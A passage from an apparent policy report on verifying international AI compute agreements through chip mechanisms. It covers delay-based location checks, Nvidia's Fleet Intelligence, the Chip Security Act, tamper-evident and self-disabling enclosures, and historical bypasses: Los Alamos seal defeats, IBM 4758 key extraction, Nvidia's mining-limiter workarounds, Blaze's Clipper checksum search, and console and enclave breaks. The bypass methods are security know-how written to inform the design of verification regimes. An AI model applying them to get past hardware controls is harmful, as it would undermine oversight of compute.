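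An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows, so the chip can appear farther from a landmark than it is, but not closer. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing could not answer a landmark in Singapore in less than 30 milliseconds. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that delay-based checks are less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and that a software-only version would be feasible and relatively cheap.

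The location check depends on the assumption that only the chip can sign the reply. If a state extracted the chip's key, a computer near the landmark could answer while the chip worked elsewhere.

Every millisecond of unexplained delay adds 150 kilometres of uncertainty. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy of these checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light travels 20 miles and back in about 0.2 milliseconds. This is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, as export controls require, but an agreement between states would often require more. The check could miss chips that a state moved from a declared data centre to a secret one ten miles away. It would also miss a change of user, since someone in another country can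 rent a chip without moving it.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) compares delay-based checks with alternatives such as inventory software and video inspections, and recommends delay-based checks backed by physical inspections. These would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". But CSET warns of "significant shortcomings" that have had too little attention. It wants a certified third party to run the landmarks, and a single organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it has changed hands several times.

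Those recommendations are for catching smugglers, who generally want to avoid attention. A state in open breach can disconnect its chips from the landmarks. The chips then stop responding to location checks but keep working. The missing responses may be the first sign of a breach, so they can add to warning time but not to defeat time.

A location check can also control whether a chip works. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that a chip could switch itself off, or limit what it does, after moving to an unauthorised area. A simpler arrangement would be for the authoriser to renew a chip's licence only if the chip had recently responded from the right place, so a chip that stopped responding would stop working when its licence expired. In an open breach, the authoriser would refuse to renew the licences anyway, so the location check would make no difference. It would matter more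 in a covert breach, because a state that wanted to move its chips secretly and keep receiving licences would have to fake their location.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers a location service, but it can't disable chips. The company announced the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional tool for data centre operators. Customers install a program on their servers that sends data on each GPU's health and software to Nvidia's cloud service. The system estimates a chip's location from this data and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). When CNBC asked whether the software could disable chips, Nvidia replied, "There is no kill switch", in a statement carried by Vietnam Star.

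On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs, known as "neoclouds", outside the United States. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool already monitored more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, although the two figures may not count quite the same chips. Voltgrid News reported that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to companies that refused. It also reported that only the two newest generations of Nvidia GPUs, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support the attestation that the tool relies on.

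The announcement shows that a manufacturer can make location reporting a condition of sale. This gives Nvidia some power over a company that wants to buy more chips next year, but much less over a government that already has the chips it needs and can delete the program from its servers.

### The Chip Security Act and the dispute over feasibility

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and it was close to becoming law at the start of December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, this was the last approval the three bills needed to be included. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for more than half a century.

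The act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and limits the requirement to techniques that are feasible at enactment, as Rehman notes. The act would not cover chips that stay in the United States, or chips that China designs and makes for itself, so it could support only part of an agreement between the two countries.

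It would also do little to stop a chip from working. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined an earlier draft in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. That draft postponed stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. It also left open what would happen if users faked their location signals or if the trusted part of the chip was compromised.

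The public argument has mostly been about whether tracking can work at all. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, doubts that it can. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a sponsor of tracking legislation, says Nvidia privately told him the opposite. "They never put anything in writing," Foster told *MIT Technology Review*, but their reaction to the technical proposals was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that the magazine published the interview on 12 November 2026 and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

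Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but other evidence supports it. Two people told Reuters that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, cites working prototypes on H100s. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers makes it harder for the industry to argue that location checks are infeasible.

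Critics have a stronger case when they question how useful the location results are. Tech Policy Press published an argument that a chip's location means little without context, because a GPU in Singapore could be working for an American company or for an intermediary with ties to China. The evidence that tracking works also comes mostly from cooperative settings, such as Google tracking its own chips. The prototypes don't show how long the checks would hold up against a state that wanted to break an agreement and was trying to deceive the inspectors.

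Newsroom America reports that Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would go beyond tracking. An advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, and the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

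## Tamper-evident and self-disabling enclosures

A licence check offers little protection if an attacker can open the server and tamper with the circuit that performs it. Petrie's off-switch design addresses this by spreading thousands of checks across the silicon. The flexHEG design instead relies on one main checker inside a protective enclosure. The enclosure adds to defeat time only if breaching it sets the state back, which depends on what the breach does to the chip.

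### The guarantee processor

In flexHEG, Petrie and colleagues place the supervising chip, called the *guarantee processor*, between the accelerator and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction. It can sign statements about that traffic and encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. In some configurations it can also block the accelerator, for example if the owner hasn't installed a firmware update for three months.

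Rival governments would have to trust the guarantee processor, so it has to be simple enough to inspect. Accelerators are too complex for this. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that a leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and that nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. A guarantee processor could be much smaller and open source, and each government could take random samples apart to compare them with the published design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and settle disagreements by majority vote. The processors don't have to be fast, because about 1/192 of the power of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU would be enough to redo a sample of the accelerator's calculations and compare the results with what the owner claimed.

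The safest place for the guarantee processor is on the accelerator's own silicon, but that requires a new chip design. Petrie and Aarne think outside engineers would do better to start with the network card, which operators can replace and which links an accelerator to the rest of the data centre. An attacker could disconnect a separate card more easily than a circuit inside the chip, so this version depends more on the enclosure.

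### Detecting an intruder

Enclosures usually detect a break-in with a mesh, a fine conducting track that winds back and forth through the walls. A circuit inside continuously measures the track's resistance or capacitance (its ability to hold charge). If someone cuts or drills through the wall, the reading changes.

Another option is a *physically unclonable function*, or PUF, which relies on the fact that no two enclosure walls have exactly the same electrical properties. The device measures its own wall and calculates a secret key from the result, so damage to the wall destroys the key. A PUF needs no battery, because the key doesn't have to be stored when the power is off. But calculating the key might take seconds, and the enclosure may have only milliseconds to respond to some attacks. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest combining a PUF with active sensors.

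Other sensors can detect attacks that use lasers, radiation or sudden changes in voltage or temperature. Each sensor should be able to trigger the response by itself, so that an attacker can't succeed by disabling just one.

A self-disabling enclosure needs backup power, or an attacker could defeat it by unplugging it. A battery can supply that power, but the designer must decide what happens when it runs low. If nothing happens, the attacker can wait for the battery to go flat. If a low battery triggers the enclosure to disable the chips, an owner who leaves them in a warehouse for too long will lose them.

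### Erasing keys and destroying chips

The mildest response is to erase the secrets inside the enclosure, including the key that signs attestations. The chip can still compute, but it can no longer prove anything to an inspector. Petrie and Aarne also describe three ways to disable the chip permanently:

- Capacitors store charge during normal operation and release it into critical circuits, which burns them out. Engineers could add these to existing accelerators.
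- Antifuses are tiny gaps in the circuitry that a high voltage closes for good. A chip could contain millions of them and work only while they had the right pattern. This would be very effective, but the manufacturer would have to design it into the chip.
- Nanothermite is a material that burns very hot when a small electrical pulse ignites it. A layer on the chip's surface could destroy the circuits underneath. This is the most experimental of the three.

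Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise, someone who stole the firmware update key might be able to destroy a rival's entire fleet.

### Who minds leaving evidence

To prevent covert defeat, an enclosure only has to ensure that tampering leaves a mark the state can't repair before an inspector's next visit. It doesn't have to keep the state out or damage the chip.

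Inspectors can detect an erased key without visiting the site. Harack and colleagues describe signed "liveness pings" that each piece of hardware would answer every few seconds, which a chip that had lost its key could not do. However, AI chips often fail for ordinary reasons, so a missing answer would justify further investigation but not an accusation. Cameras, microphones and vibration sensors could give inspectors more evidence without revealing what the chips were computing.

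None of this hinders a state that has openly left the agreement. It doesn't even need the attestation key, because it is no longer trying to convince anyone that it is complying.

Secure enclosures originally protected devices whose main value was the keys inside them. If a bank's security module erases its keys when a thief opens it, the thief gets nothing of value. An accelerator is valuable for its arithmetic, which it can do equally well without an attestation key.

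A designer could try to make the chip depend on the key from the PUF, for instance by encrypting its firmware with that key, so that a chip with a damaged enclosure would fail to start. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker, because obtaining the firmware once would be enough to unlock every device (a class break), and a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

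An enclosure therefore delays an overt violator only if it destroys the chip before the intruder can stop it. In the earlier example of a state with 100,000 governed chips, the forbidden run took 129 days if the technicians ruined no chips and 215 if they ruined half. Marks on the enclosures would not lengthen the run in either case. Enclosures that destroyed nine chips in ten would lengthen it to about 910 days.

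The technicians would get better with practice, though. Suppose they lost 1,000 chips, 1% of the state's fleet, while learning to save half of the rest instead of a tenth. The run would then take about 217 days, nearly two years less than without the practice. The state could also have practised before the breach, on chips it had reported as broken.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which has to get out through the enclosure. The enclosure's wall could go between the chip and its cooler, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the wall also surrounds the cooler, the heat carried by the air or liquid coolant still has to cross it. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, and using radio signals to check that nobody has changed the foam's shape.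 For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so that no coolant crosses the wall.

Repairs are a bigger problem. Hardware faults stopped Meta's Llama 3 training run roughly 360 times. That is one fault per accelerator every six or seven years, or about 11 a year for a rack of 72. A restart probably clears many of them, but even if only one in ten needed a technician, someone would have to open each rack about once a year, and a fleet of 100,000 chips would need about four repairs a day.

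One solution is to seal spare chips inside the enclosure and leave broken ones in place. This suits Nvidia's 72-chip rack, where the chips communicate through central switches. It suits Google's accelerators less well, because they form a grid and a dead chip leaves a gap that data has to travel around. Harack and colleagues consider having an inspector watch every repair, but want more research on how much this would slow the data centre.

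A false alarm in a tamper-evident enclosure leads to an inspection, but in a self-disabling one it destroys a chip, or 72 chips if the enclosure holds a rack. If one chip in 1,000 destroyed itself by mistake each year, the owner of 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. That seems bearable for a fleet worth $3 billion. An event that set off many enclosures at once would be much worse. A failure of the building's cooling could do this, because it can cause a rapid rise in temperature, which is also one of the signs of an attack.

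Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would accept a data centre costing 1–2% more in typical circumstances, 5% more to satisfy regulations, and 20% more with high-level political support. For a $30,000 chip, those percentages give a budget of $300 to $6,000 for the enclosure, its cooling and any chips it destroys by mistake.

### From one chip to a whole building

An enclosure around a single chip leaves an attacker the least space to work in. Tampering with the logic inside would probably take advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire individual circuits. But engineers would have to design each enclosure for one type of chip. Server trays and racks come in standard sizes, so enclosures for them would be quicker to design and could hold many kinds of accelerator. These larger enclosures also have more surface to protect, and one successful break-in gives the attacker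 access to every chip inside.

Harack and colleagues describe a sealed enclosure as large as a shipping container, an idea they call highly speculative. It is meant for armed forces that want to prove what their AI chips are doing without revealing the chips' location. Inspectors would check the hardware and seal the container, and its owner could then take it anywhere, as long as it kept sending signed data. If it lost contact for more than an agreed number of seconds, the owner would have to bring it back for inspection. The container's sensors might still give away its position, because a rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and use the time at which the sensors registered it to work out how far away the container was.

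The largest enclosure is the data centre itself, with its locks, guards and cameras. It is the easiest kind to set up, since data centres already have these protections, but the least useful in an open breach, because the state controls the building as soon as the inspectors leave. It works well in combination with chip-sized enclosures, because guards and cameras make it hard to bring the necessary tools near the chips while the agreement lasts, and the smaller enclosures remain in place after it ends.

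### The Los Alamos seal tests

Early versions of flexHEG might rely on ordinary seals, along with locks, simple sensors and cameras. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data-centre accelerators would take only 2–10 person-years of work, but seals have a poor record of detecting tampering.

Roger Johnston and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years trying to get past seals without leaving evidence. They began with 94 types, from cheap adhesive tape to expensive optical and electronic devices. *Physical security and tamper-indicating devices* reports that they defeated all 94 with quick, cheap and low-tech methods, and that a seal's price was a poor guide to its security. Los Alamos National Laboratory (1997) reported 132 successful entries, in which the researchers either opened and resealed the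 original seal or replaced it with a counterfeit.

The total later grew to 244 seal designs, whose prices differed by a factor of 10,000. More than half were in use for critical applications, and 19% had some role in nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material. *ShmooCon talk 2010* (2010) presented these results and concluded that "Seals are easy to defeat", based on how quickly one person could defeat them using only low-tech methods.

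Seals like these would be a weak obstacle even to a state that wanted to hide its work. Assuming each seal took five minutes to defeat, 50 people could defeat 100,000 in about a month. A state violating the rules openly wouldn't bother to hide its tampering. Johnston explained in American Scientist (2006) that seals, unlike locks, are not designed to resist a break-in or seriously delay it.

The tests may overstate the danger in a data centre, where a cheat would also have to deal with cameras, and where inspectors would need to find only one badly resealed enclosure among thousands. The Los Alamos researchers also thought that small, cheap changes to many seals, or to how people used them, would greatly improve them.

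*New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) explains that an ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide or erase it. The paper proposes an "anti-evidence" seal, which starts out with secret information and loses it when someone opens the seal. An intruder would then have to restore a secret that no longer exists, which is much harder than repairing a scratch. Key erasure in flexHEG works on the same principle, so the record of ordinary seals is not a good guide to how well it would perform.

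### The IBM 4758

The IBM 4758 is more similar to flexHEG. Banks used this card, worth about $4,000, to guard cryptographic keys, including those that protected their cash machines. Most of the card sat inside a tamper-resistant enclosure with backup batteries. The card was the first device of its type to reach the top level of the US government's standard for tamper resistance, according to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*.

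In 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Richard Clayton and Mike Bond, extracted keys from the card without opening the enclosure. They exploited a weakness in the software that banks used to give the card instructions, tricking it into releasing keys in a form they could crack. Their paper, *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, describes collecting the necessary data in a single ten-minute session and then cracking the keys with cheap hardware. They planned to finish within a few days, before the bank's security systems could raise the alarm.

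IBM fixed the flaw. In February 2002 Arnold (2002), who worked for the company, wrote that the researchers were satisfied with the repair and that nobody had reported a real attack of this kind.

We can learn little from the case about how long the enclosure would have survived a physical attack, because Clayton and Bond didn't need to try one. But it does give a reason to worry about the guarantee processor. Even an excellent enclosure can contain a computer that accepts input from outside, and a guarantee processor would have to accept licences, firmware updates, and all the data on its way to the accelerator. A mistake in how it handled any of these might let an attacker defeat every chip of that type without breaching the enclosures.

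### Whether an enclosure could hold off a state

When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, IBM and Private Machines were selling four devices with the top rating for physical security. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. This is weak evidence that states can't break them, because a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet. The manufacturers also reveal little about how the devices are defended, so outsiders can't judge their security from the design.

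Petrie and Aarne conclude that the best current enclosures are very difficult to get past, but that states can "likely compromise" them, and that the cost of doing so for each additional device is hard to estimate. Yet in the worked example, the work needed per chip determined whether the lock delayed the state for weeks or for years. Nobody outside government seems to know which delay is more realistic for an enclosure that hasn't been built yet.

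Ansari argues that tamper resistance doesn't have to be perfect. Tampering by companies and criminals only has to cost more than compliance, while tampering by states only has to leave evidence that somebody can find later. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors similarly try to detect the diversion of nuclear material but can't physically prevent it. Detection is a reasonable standard for an agreement whose members want to stay in it and mainly fear secret cheating. It is still hard to meet, since Harack and colleagues consider both tamper evidence and tamper resistance very difficult to achieve against a state that spends enough time and money.

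But Ansari's standard doesn't help when a state no longer cares who finds the evidence. If chip mechanisms are meant to delay a state that has openly left an agreement, their enclosures must destroy chips faster than the state can learn to save them. Petrie and Aarne's first project aims only for tamper evidence. They suggest that an enclosure that withstands an overt state attack could be a separate project, and that governments with access to classified research might be better placed to judge whether it is possible.

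## Two defeated restrictions: Nvidia's mining limiter and the Clipper chip

No AI agreement has yet tested a chip mechanism, but people have defeated other restrictions on hardware they owned. From February 2021 Nvidia slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of its consumer graphics cards, and by May 2022 miners could restore full speed on most models. In 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls and data but gave investigators a way to read them. A year later one researcher showed how to keep the encryption while blocking investigators' access. Users could apply both bypasses without opening a chip.

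### The mining limiter

In early 2021 miners were buying up graphics cards to earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Their income depended on how many guesses per second a card could make at a mathematical puzzle. In February Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver (the software a computer uses to operate the card) for its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia also launched a separate line of cards for miners.

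The limit was narrow. A day after the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* reported that the card still mined other coins at full speed. Ethereum was also an unusually easy target. *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (Smith, 2021) explains that mining it consists almost entirely of fetching data from random places in memory, which looks quite different from running a game.

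The card went on sale on 25 February, and Nvidia itself undid the limit within three weeks. In March it gave developers and Windows testers a trial driver that lacked part of the limiting code, and two hardware news sites found they could mine at full speed with it. The card accepts only drivers signed by Nvidia, but this one was signed and had no expiry date, according to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies had already spread. The limit still had some effect, because the driver worked only on Windows and some other checks still worked, including one for the narrow connections that mining rigs often use.

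The signature check worked as Nvidia designed it. A state that obtained a signed test version of a governed chip's firmware wouldn't need to steal the signing key or find a flaw. The maker would probably need such versions for testing, but it could make each one run only on particular chips and for a few weeks.

Nvidia's fix protected only new cards. From mid-May 2021 it shipped RTX 3060s that did not work with older drivers. It probably did this by blowing tiny fuses in the cards, as Smith (2021) inferred in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. Anyone who had bought a 3060 in the previous 11 weeks could keep using the leaked driver. Later that month Nvidia extended the limit, under the name Lite Hash Rate (LHR), to newly made cards of three models more powerful than the 3060. Earlier cards of those models had no limit, so miners could also look for older stock.

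### From half speed to full speed

The developers of mining programs then recovered the speed in steps:

| Date | Source of the bypass | Share of full Ethereum speed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | None (limiter introduced) | about 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia's test driver, on early RTX 3060s | 100% in some configurations |
| August 2021 | NBMiner, a mining program | 68–70% |
| 7 May 2022 | NiceHash, a mining software company | 100% on most models |
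| 8 May 2022 | NBMiner | 100% |
| 19 May 2022 | NiceHash, on the two models with the newest limiter | 90% |

TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported the August update, which restored up to 70% of mining performance less than three months after the LHR cards went on sale. Another program, T-Rex, used the remaining 30% of the card's capacity to mine a second coin. The limiter still slowed Ethereum mining, but miners no longer had to leave much of the card idle.

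Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* tested the full bypass on an RTX 3080 Ti, one of the most powerful cards with the limiter. The card's speed rose from 77 million to about 109 million guesses per second. This was a class break, since every owner of a supported card could download the same program. Kryptex (2022), which offered NBMiner's version of the bypass the next day, told its customers to update the driver, update the mining software and start mining. Nvidia could have blocked the bypass in a later driver, but miners didn't have to install it.

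### The theft at Nvidia

Between the partial and full bypasses, hackers stole data from Nvidia. The company discovered the intrusion on 23 February 2022 and confirmed that the hackers had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information, according to IT Pro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*. A group called Lapsus$ took credit and claimed to have spent a week inside Nvidia's servers and copied at least a terabyte of data, PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter* reported.

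Lapsus$ demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter, and later that it make its drivers open source. The stolen files included source code for drivers and firmware, and the group offered to sell a complete bypass for the second version of the limiter, according to TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* (2022). Nvidia kept the limiter, and police appear to have arrested members of the group before it could publish a bypass.

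NiceHash released its own full bypass ten weeks after Nvidia discovered the theft. It did not explain the method, as HotHardware's *NiceHash Unlocks 100% Of NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 30 LHR Mining Limiter* noted, so outsiders can't tell whether the stolen code helped. If it did, the limiter might have lasted longer without the theft, but the designers of an AI agreement could not count on that extra time because a state could steal source code too. Lapsus$ was a loose collective that included teenagers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lapsus$ Hackers' Corporate Exploits Draw US Cyber Board Scrutiny* (2023). In its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), a US government inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board asked how companies that such a group had breached so easily could expect to keep out states.

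### How much the limiter achieved

The LHR version held, at least partly, for almost a year. By the time it fell, mining was much less attractive. Tom's Hardware calculated in May 2022 that an RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day and would take nearly a year to pay for itself. Ethereum stopped using graphics cards that September, and Nvidia removed the limiter in October. Ridley's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* described it as "practically pointless" by then.

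The limiter cost miners some income for most of the period when it mattered, but it doesn't seem to have done much for the gamers it was meant to help. TechPowerUp (2022) attributed lower card prices to the crash in cryptocurrencies and the change in Ethereum.

A similar limit on AI training would delay a breakout less than an unbreakable licence would. In the worked example, halving the chips' speed would lengthen the forbidden run only from 87 days to 174 if nobody defeated the limit. A partial bypass that restored the chips to 70% of full speed would cut this to 124 days. Attackers may therefore avoid most of the delay without removing the restriction completely.

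### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls. The US government worried that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps, and the National Security Agency (NSA) "hurriedly" drew up an alternative, the Clipper chip, according to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011). The government persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy a large number of the devices, which sold for over $1,000 each.

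Clipper used a strong secret cipher inside a tamper-resistant package. Two chips agreed on a *session key*, a secret number for one conversation or message. The sending chip then transmitted an extra block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, containing an encrypted copy of the session key. Two government agencies each held half of the number needed to decrypt that copy. With both halves and legal authorisation, investigators could recover the session key and read the conversation. To stop users from leaving out the access field, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a valid one.

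Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wanted to know how well the chips enforced this rule. The NSA gave him prototype cards for encrypting email and files and agreed to let him publish whatever he found. The cards contained a related chip with the same access feature. He connected a card to a workstation and experimented with it through its standard interface. He did not try to break the cipher, which was still secret, or take the chip apart.

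### A 16-bit check

Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, found that the receiving chip couldn't directly check whether an access field contained the right session key. The field's copy of the session key was encrypted with a key belonging to the sender's chip, which the receiver didn't have. The receiver relied on a *checksum*, a short number calculated from the session key and the other data. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so about one random field in 65,536 ($2^{16}$) would pass.

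A user could therefore search for a field that the other chip would accept but that was useless to investigators. Each attempt took about 38 milliseconds on one card, so the average search would take

$$2^{16} \times 0.038\ \text{s} \approx 2{,}490\ \text{s} \approx 42\ \text{minutes}.$$

Sixty cards working in parallel would take less than 45 seconds. The other party could be using an unmodified system. Blaze built a file-storage program that used the method, and apart from the delay it worked like the approved version. He also described simpler ways for two cooperating users to avoid sending the access field at all.

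Some of this was apparent without any hardware. Blaze credits Ken Shirriff with suggesting in an online newsgroup in January 1994 that the checksum might be vulnerable to this kind of search.

The method was too slow for most phone calls, since few people would wait 42 minutes to connect. They couldn't do the search in advance because the two devices normally chose a new key for each call. According to an article in the archive of the digital-rights group EFF, AT&T argued that its Clipper telephone differed from the card because the phone's users had no access to the field. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist whom the government had chosen to help evaluate the system, told The New York Times (1994) that the flaw did not undermine Clipper.

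In its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, NIST, the government's standards agency, said that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a user could nullify the access feature with substantial time and trouble. It argued that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would find it easier to use different encryption. This may have been partly an after-the-fact defence, since Blaze understood that the NSA planned to add features to discourage his attacks. But if the statement was accurate, the designers never meant the restriction to stop a determined owner.

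A longer checksum would have taken much longer to defeat. At the same speed, one card would need about five years to get past a 32-bit checksum, and 60 cards would need about a month. One card would need over 20 billion years to get past a 64-bit checksum. But the access field had no spare room, so a checksum that long would probably have required engineers to redesign much of the system. A longer checksum also wouldn't have stopped two cooperating users from leaving the field out. Blaze considered having the chip destroy itself after too many invalid fields, but an enemy could then destroy it by adding noise to the line. A false alarm could likewise disable an AI chip in a self-disabling enclosure.

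### Why Clipper disappeared

Blaze's paper made the front page of *The New York Times*, but he later judged that it had at most hastened Clipper's end. A database of everyone's keys would have been an attractive target for thieves. Clipper also required special hardware just as ordinary software was making encryption almost free, and many people distrusted a secret cipher from an intelligence agency. Only AT&T ever made a full product with the system. By the end of the 1990s, the government had given up and relaxed its export rules on strong encryption.

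These were reasons not to buy Clipper, and they are little help in estimating how long its restriction would have held. A state in an AI agreement might be unable to avoid a chip mechanism, if every new accelerator came with one. The technical flaw is more relevant. Blaze attributed it to the wiretapper taking no active part in the exchange and having to rely on a chip in the user's hands to enforce the rule. Petrie's off-switch is stronger in this respect because it needs fresh licences from outside. Usage counts reported by the owner's own software are more like Clipper.

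### What the two cases say about defeat time

Both cases suggest that attackers will look for a mistake in the logic before they attack the silicon. Blaze worked largely alone, and private developers wrote the mining programs. A state could do at least as well against the same designs, and would probably be much faster.

But neither 42 minutes nor even a year is a good estimate for a carefully designed chip mechanism. Nvidia had only a modest interest in a strong limiter. It earned money from every card, whoever bought it, and Smith suggests that it partly wanted to steer miners towards its more expensive mining cards and avoid a later flood of used ones. It left its top model, the RTX 3090, unrestricted because miners found that card less profitable. The Clipper designers had a stronger motive but little time, and they kept most of the details secret from researchers who might have found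 the flaw earlier. The parties to an AI agreement could publish the designs and pay rival laboratories to attack them before anyone relied on them.

The attackers were also much weaker than a state. None had a national laboratory or hundreds of specialists, so a state might still defeat a better design quickly. The two cases therefore don't establish a minimum or maximum for how long a state would need to defeat a good mechanism.

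The mining limiter and the Clipper chip may be a better guide to a mechanism designed in a hurry than to a carefully designed one. Governments that reached an agreement in a crisis would be tempted by a quick design, such as Petrie's three-month version of the firmware licence. Outsiders would then have little time to look for mistakes like those Nvidia and the NSA made.

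## How long secure hardware has held against public attackers

Nvidia's mining limiter and the Clipper chip were weak designs, but some companies have tried much harder to control hardware after selling it. Games consoles are designed to run only programs that their makers have approved. Security chips are designed to keep their keys secret from whoever holds the chip, and processor enclaves are designed to hide their contents even from the people who run the machine. Hobbyists and academics have publicly attacked all three for about 25 years.

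In the table below, a "break" means somebody publicly showed how to run unapproved programs on the device, extract a secret its security depended on, or pass its checks without the protection those checks are meant to confirm. Smaller leaks don't count as breaks.

| Device | On sale | First public break | Access needed | Equipment cost | Did it scale to other units? | Could the maker repair it? |
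|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 2001 | 2002 | Opened console | Hobbyist parts | Yes, all shared one key | Only in new consoles |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 2006 (software), 2011 (hardware) | Console, later with an added chip | Tens of dollars | Yes, with work on each console | The software flaw only |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 2010 | Opened console, later software only | Low | Yes, through one signing key | Partly |
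| PlayStation 4 | 2013 | 2015 | Software | None beyond the console | Yes, until owners updated | Yes |
| Xbox One | 2013 | 2026 | Opened console | Specialised tools | Original model only, one at a time | No |
| Nintendo Switch | 2017 | 2018 | A cable | A few dollars | Yes, about the first 15 months' consoles | Only in new consoles |
| Infineon SLE 66 security chip | about 2005 | 2010 | Bare chip in a laboratory | Specialised laboratory | One chip at a time | Only in new chips |
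| iPhone Secure Enclave | 2013 | 2020 | Phone in hand | Not public | Models up to 2017 | Only in new phones |
| Intel SGX | 2015 | 2018 | Software | None beyond a computer | Yes | Yes |
| AMD SEV-SNP, first generation | 2021 | 2021 | Opened server | Cheap parts | One chip at a time | Only in new chips |
| Intel TDX | 2023 | 2025 | Opened server | Under $1,000 | Yes, one stolen key can vouch for any machine | Only in new chips |
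| Nvidia confidential computing (H100) | 2023 | 2025 | A key stolen from an Intel processor | Under $1,000 | Yes | Probably, by tying each report to one machine |

Eight of the twelve devices were broken within about three years of going on sale. The twelve are well-known devices rather than a random sample, and being broken is one way a device becomes well known. The time a device had been on sale can also be much longer than the time anyone spent attacking it.

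### Games consoles

A console maker has much the same problem as the designer of a licensed AI chip. The customer keeps the device at home, can take it apart, and can buy more if the first few stop working.

Microsoft put the same secret key in every original Xbox. Andrew Huang, a graduate student at MIT, recovered it from his own console about six months after the launch, and the same key worked for all the others. Sony avoided this mistake with the PlayStation 3 by keeping the signing key out of the console. But Sony made an error in generating the signatures, and in December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that anyone could calculate the signing key from signatures Sony had already published.

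A similar error could undermine chip licences. Petrie's off-switch design might need billions of signatures a day, and the state under restriction would receive the signatures for its own chips. The state's cryptographers could search them for such an error without tampering with any hardware.

Attackers defeated the Nintendo Switch's security through a flaw in the permanent start-up code of its main processor, which Nvidia made. Two groups published attacks in April 2018, and neither attack required opening the console. Nintendo had sold more than 15 million consoles by then and could fix the flaw only in those it had not yet built.

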